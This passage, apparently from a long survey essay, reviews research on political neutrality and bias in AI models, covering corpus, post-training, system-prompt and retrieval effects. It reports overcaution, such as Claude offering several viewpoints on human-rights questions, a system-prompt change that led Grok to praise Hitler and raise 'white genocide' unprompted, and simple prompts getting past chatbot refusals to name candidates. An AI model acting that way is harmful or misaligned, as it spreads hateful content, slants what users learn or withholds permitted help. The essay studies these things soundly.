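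Equal treatment could mean reaching equally favourable conclusions about both sides, but this produces false balance whenever one side has better evidence. It could also mean applying the same tests to both sides and letting the conclusions depend on the evidence. Applying the same tests is most useful for catching double standards. Anyone who defends South Carolina's right to leave the Union should explain why New York had no right to free a slave on its own soil, and anyone who praises New York should explain the difference too.

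It is also a sensible baseline for questions that evidence can't settle. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 39% of Americans supported removing Confederate monuments and 44% opposed it. An AI that writes a strong speech for one side should be willing to write an equally strong one for the other, whatever it concludes about the cause of the Civil War.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that an AI can't be truly neutral by any standard. By neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give four theoretical reasons:

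- Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares.
- There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political positions too.
- Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can confirm that an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its intent is hidden.

They also give two technical reasons: training data and human ratings carry biases into a model, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer because its answers vary randomly.

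Some of these reasons prove less than the title suggests. The point about moderates is a good objection to using the middle of public opinion as a baseline, but it doesn't apply to the other three baselines. The point about the stronger side concerns effects, and a referee who lets play continue may help the better team without favouring it. Slant is a pattern, so random variation doesn't count as slant, and researchers can look for patterns across thousands of answers without knowing anyone's intent.

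The argument from values is harder to answer. Someone who believes that heretics should be silenced won't regard an even-handed AI as neutral. But Fisher and colleagues concede that people who accept tolerance may be able to achieve one kind of neutrality by justifying rules without assuming that one idea of the good life is best. So their argument supports only the narrower conclusion that an AI can't be neutral in all its effects or seem neutral to everyone. It might still follow rules that people with different politics could accept.

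They don't recommend giving up. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. Applied to the question of what caused the Civil War, these would look something like this:

| Technique | What the user would get |
|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as when the fighting began |
| Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable explanation |
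| Output transparency | An answer with a label describing its bias |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other user |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own views |
| System transparency | A published description of the model's general leanings |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are opposites, so they can't both approximate the same ideal. The choice between them matters a great deal for history. A reflectively neutral AI might be harmless when someone wants help writing a speech, but it would tell one person that the Civil War was about slavery and another that it was about states' rights. Pluralism depends on which views count as "reasonable", a term Fisher and colleagues admit is contentious. They also warn that pluralism can make weak views look as credible as strong ones.

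Their experiment runs into the problem of the criterion. They put political questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, and compared the responses with the techniques they thought each type of question called for. GPT-4o came closest to using those techniques. It presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while R1 took a side on about 21% of them. But GPT-4o also labelled the responses, including its own, and when two people checked a small sample, the agreement rate was 75%.

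The researchers, who call their desired responses subjective, also decided that questions about universal human rights needed a direct answer. Claude gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of these questions, and the researchers treated this as excessive caution. A government that rejects some of those rights would have scored the same answers as closer to neutral. Most people would think the researchers' standard was better, and it was, but the researchers preferred it for a moral reason.

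### Accounts that fail by every standard

People can reject a bad history without first agreeing on one standard for judging it. One account is worse than another if it does worse by every standard that anyone can reasonably defend.

An account of secession that quotes Georgia's complaint about lighthouses but never mentions slavery ignores most of what Georgia's delegates wrote and contradicts nearly all specialists. It leaves out one side entirely. It doesn't even reflect public opinion in 2011, when almost half of Americans named slavery as the main cause or an equal one. An AI can safely flag this omission and show the missing passages to anyone who doubts it.

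Whether a short history should give the compact argument a sentence or a page depends on which of the four baselines is used. An AI that picks a length has also picked a baseline, and it should tell the reader which.

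## Do AI models reproduce the values of the people who make them?

The baseline an AI system uses is rarely stated. Many people suspect that it is the politics of whoever built the system, but "whoever built the system" could mean the engineers, the company's owner, or the society whose language and assumptions they share. If a Chinese model praises the Communist Party, its developer may have trained it to do so, or the model may have learned to do so from Chinese newspapers.

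A model can pick up values from its training corpus, the ratings and written principles used in post-training, its system prompt, and the sources it retrieves. Developers write the system prompt, so a slant there is good evidence of what they or their employer wanted. Because developers write very little of the corpus, a slant in it is better evidence of who publishes a lot of text than of what the developers wanted.

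### Describing political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. They used prompts like "Tell me about Edward Snowden" to resemble ordinary use. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourably the writer of each description seemed to view the person. The researchers tagged each figure with causes that person supported or opposed, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags.

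American companies' models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese companies' models answering in Chinese were generally more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority.

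Gemini and Grok differed as their makers' reputations would suggest, but this was less true of the other American models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. In China, Baidu's model was more favorable to China and Russia than Alibaba's. The researchers suggest that Baidu designs for the domestic market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad. If so, a model may reflect the values of the customers its maker wants to attract rather than the maker's own.

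The method can't show whether two models describe a politician differently or just grade descriptions differently, because each model graded its own work. A single outside grader would separate these possibilities. The researchers also didn't try to identify what caused the differences, since most developers disclose too little about how they build their models, so the title overstates what the study shows. The study has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Dolan reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that Tijl De Bie, a co-author of the study, accepts that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but thinks they could matter given how widely people use AI.

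### The maker or the language?

Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English changes both the maker and the language. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in both English and Mandarin, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. They asked each model 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether it approved of how the leader handled the economy, and converted the answers to a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable).

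Subtracting the average score for authoritarian leaders from the average for democratic ones gives these gaps:

| Model | Maker's country | Gap in English | Gap in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | US | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
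| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 0.14 | 0.15 |

In English, the two Chinese models have a larger preference for democratic leaders than every American model except Grok. They would have the smallest if models simply inherited the politics of their maker's country. The preference is smaller in Mandarin than in English for six of the eight models, and the French model has the smallest preference in Mandarin. The figures for Grok and Claude are less reliable because both refused many of the questions.

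The researchers also used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes with statements such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished." All eight models agreed with these statements more in Mandarin than in English, but the difference was statistically significant for only four. On a scale from 1 to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest in English (1.89) and Llama 4 Maverick scored highest in Mandarin (3.86, slightly above the midpoint).

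In a third test, the models named role models for 222 nationalities. An AI judge classed 36% of the politicians they named in English as authoritarian, and 42% in Mandarin. Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad were among them. This is weaker evidence of political sympathy, because a country ruled mostly by autocrats has few other famous politicians, and the models may have taken "role model" to mean an important person. When the researchers defined the term as someone worthy of emulation, the models named fewer authoritarian figures but still named some.

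### The corpus

One explanation for the effect of language is that a model learns each language from different texts, some of which governments control. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in six studies, reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026).

The researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for Chinese documents that shared runs of words with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, which is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models had evidently trained on similar material, because when the researchers gave them the first half of a distinctive state media phrase, the models completed it 3% to 10% of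 the time.

None of this shows that the material changes a model's answers, so the researchers tested this by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that state-scripted news produced more pro-government answers than other Chinese text did.

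The researchers found the same pattern in commercial models. Nine people compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions and rated the Chinese one as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons, without knowing which language each answer had come from. Across 37 countries, models were more favourable to a government in its own country's language when the press there was less free. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the audits on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this pro-government tilt. The comparison between countries and the Llama experiment together make a strong case for causation, though the comparison alone can't prove it.

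So a model's answers can reflect the values of a government that had no part in building it. Meta's engineers didn't need to share the Chinese government's views, or even know that the texts were there. This matters for correcting history because historians judge a document partly by who produced it. Unlike readers of a party newspaper, readers of a chatbot's answer usually don't know whose views they are reading.

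*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) measured the left–right balance of the public training data for three families of models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. It used AI models to label samples of the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents were political, but among these there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. OLMo 3's post-training data contained less political content, but the ratios in its two parts were 6.3 and 4.5 to 1. The true ratios may be higher, because the labelling system missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

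The researchers then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment, and found an average correlation of 0.88. However, the pretraining corpora correlated so closely with one another (0.96 on average) that a model's answers would probably also match a corpus it wasn't trained on. The result is consistent with models learning their politics from their data but, as the researchers say, doesn't establish that they do.

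Different teams assembled and filtered these corpora, but this had little effect on which way the corpora lean politically. This suggests that the lean comes mainly from what people publish online in English. It is unclear whether the lean is a bias, because nobody has established how many right-leaning documents a fair corpus would contain.

### Ratings and written principles

Developers have much more control over post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models before and after post-training, using short stories about disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The researchers asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and which less justifiably, and swapped the countries' roles so that a model couldn't seem biased towards one country just because it favoured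 defenders.

They measured each model's preference in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities. A score of 0 is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a country. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. After post-training, it scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

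Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their maker. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved against China. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. So post-training can give a model a strong national preference, but seven models are too few to show that it usually does.

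Even a clear shift in a model's answers doesn't show what its developers intended. A company that hires raters in its own country may unintentionally train their assumptions into the model. A written principle such as "be respectful of national sovereignty" could also affect answers about Taiwan or Ukraine in ways its author never considered.

The reward model trained on these ratings may also have leanings of its own, because developers usually build it from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had the models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends",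 while those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "success" and "freedom".

To find where the difference came from, the researchers compared the underlying language models directly. If *p* is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and *q* is the probability that Llama gives to it, the word's score is:

½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)

A positive score means that Llama is more likely than Gemma to answer with the word. If Llama answers "Freedom" 40% of the time and Gemma 10%, the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. The first part of the formula filters out meaningless differences. If Llama gives a nonsense word a probability of one in a million and Gemma gives it one in a billion, the ratio is huge, but the score is almost zero because both probabilities are tiny. The researchers compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models of different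 sizes, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair.

They then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preferences. The gap narrowed during training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons, and counteracting it took roughly 100,000 or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000. The experiment tested one-word answers, so it is limited evidence of how models would treat historical or political questions. But it shows that two companies could hire the same raters and still get different values because they started from different models. Nothing suggests that Google or Meta deliberately chose Gemma's preference for "love" or Llama's for "freedom".

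Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training rather than pretraining, which seems to contradict the studies of the corpus. Part of the explanation may be that a model fresh from pretraining is bad at answering questions, so a multiple-choice test can miss its leanings. They accept that they can't rule this out. They also asked about disputes between countries, while Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders and institutions. The findings are compatible if pretraining gives a model many associations and post-training strengthens some and weakens others. Llama 2's answers changed when researchers altered only its pretraining, so the claim that bias doesn't come from the data is too strong.

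### The system prompt

An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July, the company instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok soon began praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. The company also blamed an update that had made Grok more likely to echo users' extremist posts.

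The New York Times tracked how Grok's answers to an ideology survey changed over this period. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk presumably did not want these leftward changes, since he had complained that Grok was too "woke".

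The Grok episodes are the clearest evidence that an owner's wishes can affect a model's politics, and also evidence that an owner can't control the result precisely. But Grok may be unusual. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots, and only Grok's answers had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted.

If a museum built a history assistant on another company's model, visitors would get the museum's preferences as well as the developer's.

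### Retrieved sources

When a model searches before it answers, its political answers can depend on what it finds. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, researchers at Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The district made only a limited difference. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

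Grok's searches often returned nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but X also appeared in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. Searching made Grok much more likely to recommend someone. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).

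It is less clear that the sources created the preference. The models write their own search terms, and Parikh thinks those choices reflect an implicit set of values, as Сизов reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026). Begeek mentions that the researchers found extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some requests to Grok, so the system prompt may have contributed. Giving both models the same documents would help separate these explanations. If they still chose different candidates, the sources could not explain the difference.

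A search system can reflect its designers' values, for instance if they feature their company's own social network prominently, but it can also reflect the values of whoever writes the most voter guides. An AI that corrects a history book has the same weakness, because its verdict on a disputed massacre may depend on whether its search returns a government's website or a survivors' association's.

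### Grok's politics and its marketing

Musk has promoted Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to "woke" chatbots. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked Grok and five other models political questions, using a test modelled on a study by the political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues. In that study, more than 10,000 Americans judged the answers of 24 models, and nearly all the models came across as left-leaning.

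The Post's journalists recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
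| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, according to the Post's report, reprinted in Jewish World Review. Arya is a stronger counterexample to the idea that models share their makers' politics. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok trained on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers. If that is right, a company that wants a conservative model has to counteract most of what the model has already learned.

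DeepSeek's model also doesn't fit the simple view that AI models reproduce their makers' values. Its answers opposed the death penalty, which China uses and most Americans support. Yet when Messing compared nine recent models, the same DeepSeek model gave the most pro-China answers in both English and Chinese. Its answers can therefore resemble an American liberal's on one subject and the Chinese government's on another, so a single label such as "left" or "Chinese" doesn't describe them all.

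On trans rights, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone had deliberately intervened. That is plausible, given the episodes of 2025, but a match on one topic is weak evidence, because a long list of topics is likely to include a match by chance. Small differences between models also mean little. The percentages in the table would fit a set of 30 questions, in which case Claude and Grok were one answer apart.

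The test doesn't show that the left-leaning answers were wrong. The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. GPT-5.5's answer on the death penalty would count as biased if the baseline were public opinion, but might not if it were human rights law.

Grok gave mostly left-leaning arguments in June and chose mostly Republican candidates in October. xAI may have changed the model between versions 4.3 and 4.7, or the web searches may have affected its answers. The tests also measured different things, since a person can favour higher taxes on the rich and still vote Republican.

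### Do these tests measure anything real?

Many political tests make a model choose from a fixed list of answers, and critics doubt that its choice reflects how it behaves in ordinary use. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) cites Röttger and colleagues, who found that models gave substantively different answers when limited to the four options of a popular political quiz than when they could write freely. The Convovo study has this weakness. Its researchers used the models through an interface for software developers and demanded a name, but the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok refused to give one. OpenAI objected that the result therefore doesn't reflect what ChatGPT's users see. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the refusals and produced largely the same recommendations.

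The way a test handles refusals can also change how far a model appears to lean. Suppose a model declines to answer 90 out of 100 political questions and gives left-leaning answers to eight of the other ten. A test that ignores refusals will score 80% of its answers as left-leaning, although it gave left-leaning answers to only 8% of the questions. A test that doesn't allow refusals will produce a different result, because it counts 90 answers that the model would otherwise have declined to give.

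Wachter and colleagues therefore estimate the two separately, first modeling how likely a system is to avoid a question and then measuring the lean of the answers it does give. They calibrated the method with versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model that they had trained to be liberal or conservative. The ordinary versions often avoided taking a position instead of showing a bias. Those models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so the finding is more useful for designing tests than for understanding how current models behave.

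In Bladon and Bent's test, Mistral's model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9% in English, so its apparent dislike of France is based on a small part of what it might have said. In French, it gave them 60% and seemed to favour France. The change may reflect the language, but it may also reflect that the model was more likely to give a permitted answer.

Models' answers to political quizzes seem to be more stable than they used to be. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, describes a test in which 16 leading models took the same political quiz dozens of times. Changing the order and wording of the questions barely affected the results, and 15 of the models consistently scored on the left. A consistent quiz score can still poorly predict how a model would write a chapter on the Russian Revolution.

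The effect of language holds up best against these objections. It appears in free descriptions of politicians, forced answers about world leaders, blind comparisons by people, and answers to questions from real users. The Llama experiment also holds up because the researchers asked the same questions before and after the extra training, so a badly designed question would have affected both sets of answers. The same reasoning supports the finding that post-training changed Qwen, since that model assigned nearly all its probability to the permitted answers both before and after.

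The finding that most models favour left-leaning positions on American political questions is also fairly secure, because it shows up in open answers and in the judgments of thousands of readers as well as in quizzes. The size of the lean is much less certain, since it depends on the questions and the baseline. The evidence doesn't support placing a model at an exact point on a political scale, or inferring its politics from its owner's. Someone who wants an AI to correct a Chinese textbook's account of the Communist Party would learn more by asking in Chinese and English and comparing the corrections.

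## Does training a model to be truthful change its politics?

A 2024 experiment suggested that training a model on facts can itself give the model a political lean, so making a model more truthful may not make it politically neutral.

### Reward models trained on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) investigated which part of post-training pushes models to the left. They first tested three public reward models trained on people's preferences between answers. All three scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. Because people prefer answers for many reasons, the researchers then trained their own reward models only to tell true statements from false ones.

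The researchers trained reward models on four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. Each training example paired a true answer with a false one, and the models learned to score the true one higher. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each dataset, which gave 12 combinations. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. In one pair, the left-leaning statement was that investing in clean energy would create jobs, and the right-leaning one was that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money.

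The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations. Larger models usually leaned further left. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in chatbots that took a German voting-advice quiz.

The lean was small, and its direction depended on the topic. In the usual way of training a reward model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds that one answer is better than the other. A rough conversion of the study's results for the fact-trained models gives these figures:

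| Topic | Gap in score | Chance of preferring the left-leaning statement |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | 0.23 to the left | 56% |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.12 to the left | 53% |
| Renewable energy | 0.11 to the left | 53% |
| Climate change | 0.07 to the left | 52% |
| Taxation | 0.03 to the right | 49% |
| Death penalty | 0.15 to the right | 46% |

### Why facts might produce a lean

One explanation for the leftward lean is that the facts favour the left on some questions. If so, the lean should be strongest where the evidence is most one-sided, as on climate change. But it was more than three times as large on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values.

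Political items in the datasets can't explain the models' politics, because the researchers removed them before training. They found these items by searching for keywords and reading the matches. About 2% of the dataset of questions designed to elicit false answers was political, as was less than 1% of each of the other datasets. The science questions included 35 about climate change, one of which blamed recent warming on human actions. A model might still associate ordinary science with one side of politics because of its pretraining data.

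Another possibility is that the labels reflect the views of the people who wrote them. If so, labels from people with different politics should produce a different lean, but the study didn't test this. Personal views can affect labels for questions about law or economics more than labels for a question about the boiling point of water. Even among the simple AI-written statements, the researchers judged that 5% to 10% were not clearly true or false.

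The style of the data could also mislead a model. If both false and right-leaning statements contain the word "not" unusually often, a reward model might give right-leaning statements lower scores because of their wording. A much simpler model that only counts short sequences of words should then show the same lean. It did on the AI-written facts, so style may explain that result, but there was no clear relationship on the other three datasets.

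The left lean may also have existed before the researchers trained the models. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some preferences of the language models they are built on, and Pythia's pretraining data contains more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Researchers could check this by training reward models on shuffled labels, with the "true" answer in each pair chosen at random. If those models still leaned left, learning to recognise truth would not be the cause. Fulay and colleagues report no such control, so their experiment is good evidence that these fact-trained models leaned left, but much weaker evidence that training on facts caused the lean.

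### Is a left-wing lean inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, attributes models' left-leaning bias to the aims of alignment. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. He argues that "harmless" in practice means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, and that avoiding these is a progressive priority, while developers don't tell models to honour authority, loyalty or tradition. "Honest" means following the best evidence, and denying climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines is more common on the far right. He concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who treat this as a defect are arguing against alignment.

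An honest model may correct one side more often. Suppose a model checks 100 claims from each of two parties, and 30 of the first party's claims are false but only 20 of the second's. If it catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, it will flag 34 claims from the first party and 26 from the second, although it treats them identically. A count of corrections therefore can't show that a fact-checker is biased, but a comparison of its error rates for the two parties can, provided that the people who decide which claims are true are unbiased.

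But honesty settles fewer political questions than the argument requires. Evidence can show that people are warming the planet, but not whether a carbon tax is fairer than building nuclear power stations. Avoiding harm doesn't settle such questions either, because people disagree about who can be harmed and which harms matter most. Opponents of abortion believe that it kills someone, and supporters of long prison sentences are often thinking of future victims. A developer could train a model to avoid harm as these people understand it. Hagendorff accepts that a right-wing version of alignment might emphasise community, authority and sacredness, and says that developers don't currently consider these values. So the political lean he describes results from developers' choices and isn't inevitable.

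He could reply that a model with those values wouldn't really be harmless, but then the conclusion would be true by definition and not a finding about AI. He also supports his view of harm with studies that associate left-led governments with less inequality and lower military spending. The left and right disagree about whether lower military spending makes a country safer.

Two of his empirical premises are also doubtful. He suggests that the models in Fulay and colleagues' study leaned left because they acknowledged scientific consensus on issues such as climate, but that explanation doesn't fit the study's results by topic. He also says that the lean seems to come from post-training, but *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that models without post-training also gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the skew was generally milder.

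### Whom a fact-checker believes

Training can also affect how much a model's verdict depends on who makes a claim. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested this in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, using claims that PolitiFact had already rated. They attached each claim to an invented social media profile and changed only the person's job. For example, a line cook, a warehouse lead, an accountant and a vice-president at a logistics company all posted the same claim about Connecticut's income from slot machines. They then measured the probability that the model would answer "False" rather than "True".

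They call the difference between the lower-status and higher-status versions the *job gap*. It is positive when the model is more likely to call the claim false if someone with a lower-status job posts it. They measured the gap in *probits*, a scale on which 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when the model is close to undecided.

The main comparison used 1,792 claims to test six families of models before and after post-training. The job gap rose reliably in only two of them, by 0.021 in Tülu-3 70B and by 0.023 in OLMo-2 32B, or just under one percentage point. Both models used versions of Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for post-training. Tülu-3 70B started from a Llama model, and Meta's own post-training of that model changed the gap by only −0.002, so the recipe seems to be responsible for the rise. Alibaba's and Mistral's post-training had no reliable effect either, and Google's Gemma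 failed a validity check.

An effect this small could easily be an accident, because training also changes how models react to meaningless details such as a favourite colour. The researchers therefore counted only changes larger than those. The effect also appeared in two earlier runs on OLMo-2, at 0.043 on 1,000 of these claims and 0.033 on the other 792.

The researchers looked for what had changed in OLMo-2's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They could read the person's job from these numbers almost perfectly both before and after post-training, so post-training had not introduced this information. When they pushed the activations towards "lower-status job", the original model's answers moved towards "True" and the post-trained model's towards "False". This reversal appeared in the first stage of post-training, when the model learns from example conversations.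 The researchers searched 866,138 of these conversations and found no single source for it.

In its final verdicts, however, the model mostly lost a leniency towards people with lower-status jobs and didn't become noticeably harsher on them. About 2% of matched pairs got different verdicts depending on the job. Before post-training, these differences favoured people with lower-status jobs by 0.9 percentage points, and afterwards they were roughly balanced. The researchers also tested seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 10 October 2026, and found that they were no more likely to reject claims from people with lower-status jobs.

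The study's results on party labels are more relevant to politics. The researchers added "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican" to the profile for 552 politically neutral claims. Post-training made Tülu-3 70B more likely to reject a claim from the Republican than from the Democrat, by 0.064 probits, or about 2.6 percentage points. It shifted Meta's Llama the same way by 0.021 probits and OLMo-2 the opposite way by 0.024. Tülu-3 and Llama share a starting model, while Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 share a post-training recipe, so the direction seems to depend on the starting model. AlDahoul and Zaki treat these results as secondary.

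All six model families also became better at telling true claims from false ones during post-training. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen this improvement and missed the change in how much weight the model gave to different speakers. Historians also consider who is speaking, but they ask whether a witness could have known the facts or had a reason to lie. A fact-checker that gives less weight to people with low-status jobs could discount a villager's account of Kyshtym for no good reason.

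### Rewarding consistency

Developers can also try to remove slant directly. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for treating left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. As an example of uneven treatment, they cite GPT-5.5, which wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but refused to write what it called a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead.

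Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. A model has to argue that each is good, bad, right or wrong, in response to five differently worded requests. An AI judge gives two scores:

- *Sentiment consistency* measures whether the model uses similar framing and rhetoric for both subjects in a pair.
- *Helpfulness consistency* measures how fully the model does what the user asked. Despite the name, the judge scores each answer separately, so a model that refuses both sides equally gets a low score.

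The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. In half, they asked the model to explain how good or bad a particular position or person was, and rewarded it for doing so. The other half were neutral requests to "Tell me about" a controversial topic. For each of these topics, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin. A judge placed Qwen's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right).

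An answer rated 3, the midpoint of the scale, earned 4 points. A rating of 2 or 4 earned 2 points, and a rating of 1 or 5 earned 1. The researchers multiplied these points by 3 if the answer was helpful, by 1 if it was evasive and by 0 if it was useless. A balanced and helpful answer therefore earned 12 points, a balanced but evasive one earned 4, and a helpful but heavily slanted one earned 3. The multiplication stops the model from getting a high reward just by hedging.

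| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |

On a separate test with differently worded requests, the trained model's score for treating opposing sides equally also rose, from 82% to 98%. Instructions alone were less effective. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness raised its sentiment score to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness score to 52.4%.

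Training also made Qwen's policy preferences more centrist. On a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, it moved from −8.1 to −5.0. This is some evidence against Hagendorff's claim that the left-wing lean is inevitable, although he could object that a model that never refuses to argue for a political figure is less harmless.

A consistent model can still be wrong. The test's instructions tell the judge to reward specific evidence, such as dates and court cases, but not to check it, so a model could do well by inventing equally convincing evidence for both sides. The midpoint between two slanted answers isn't necessarily true either, because one side may have better evidence, as it does on the cause of the American Civil War. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus position. They also warn that if the two example answers are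 unbalanced, the trained model will treat that imbalance as balanced. They had an AI judge check the examples for this, but what counted as left and right still depended largely on Gemini.

### An American correction of a Chinese model

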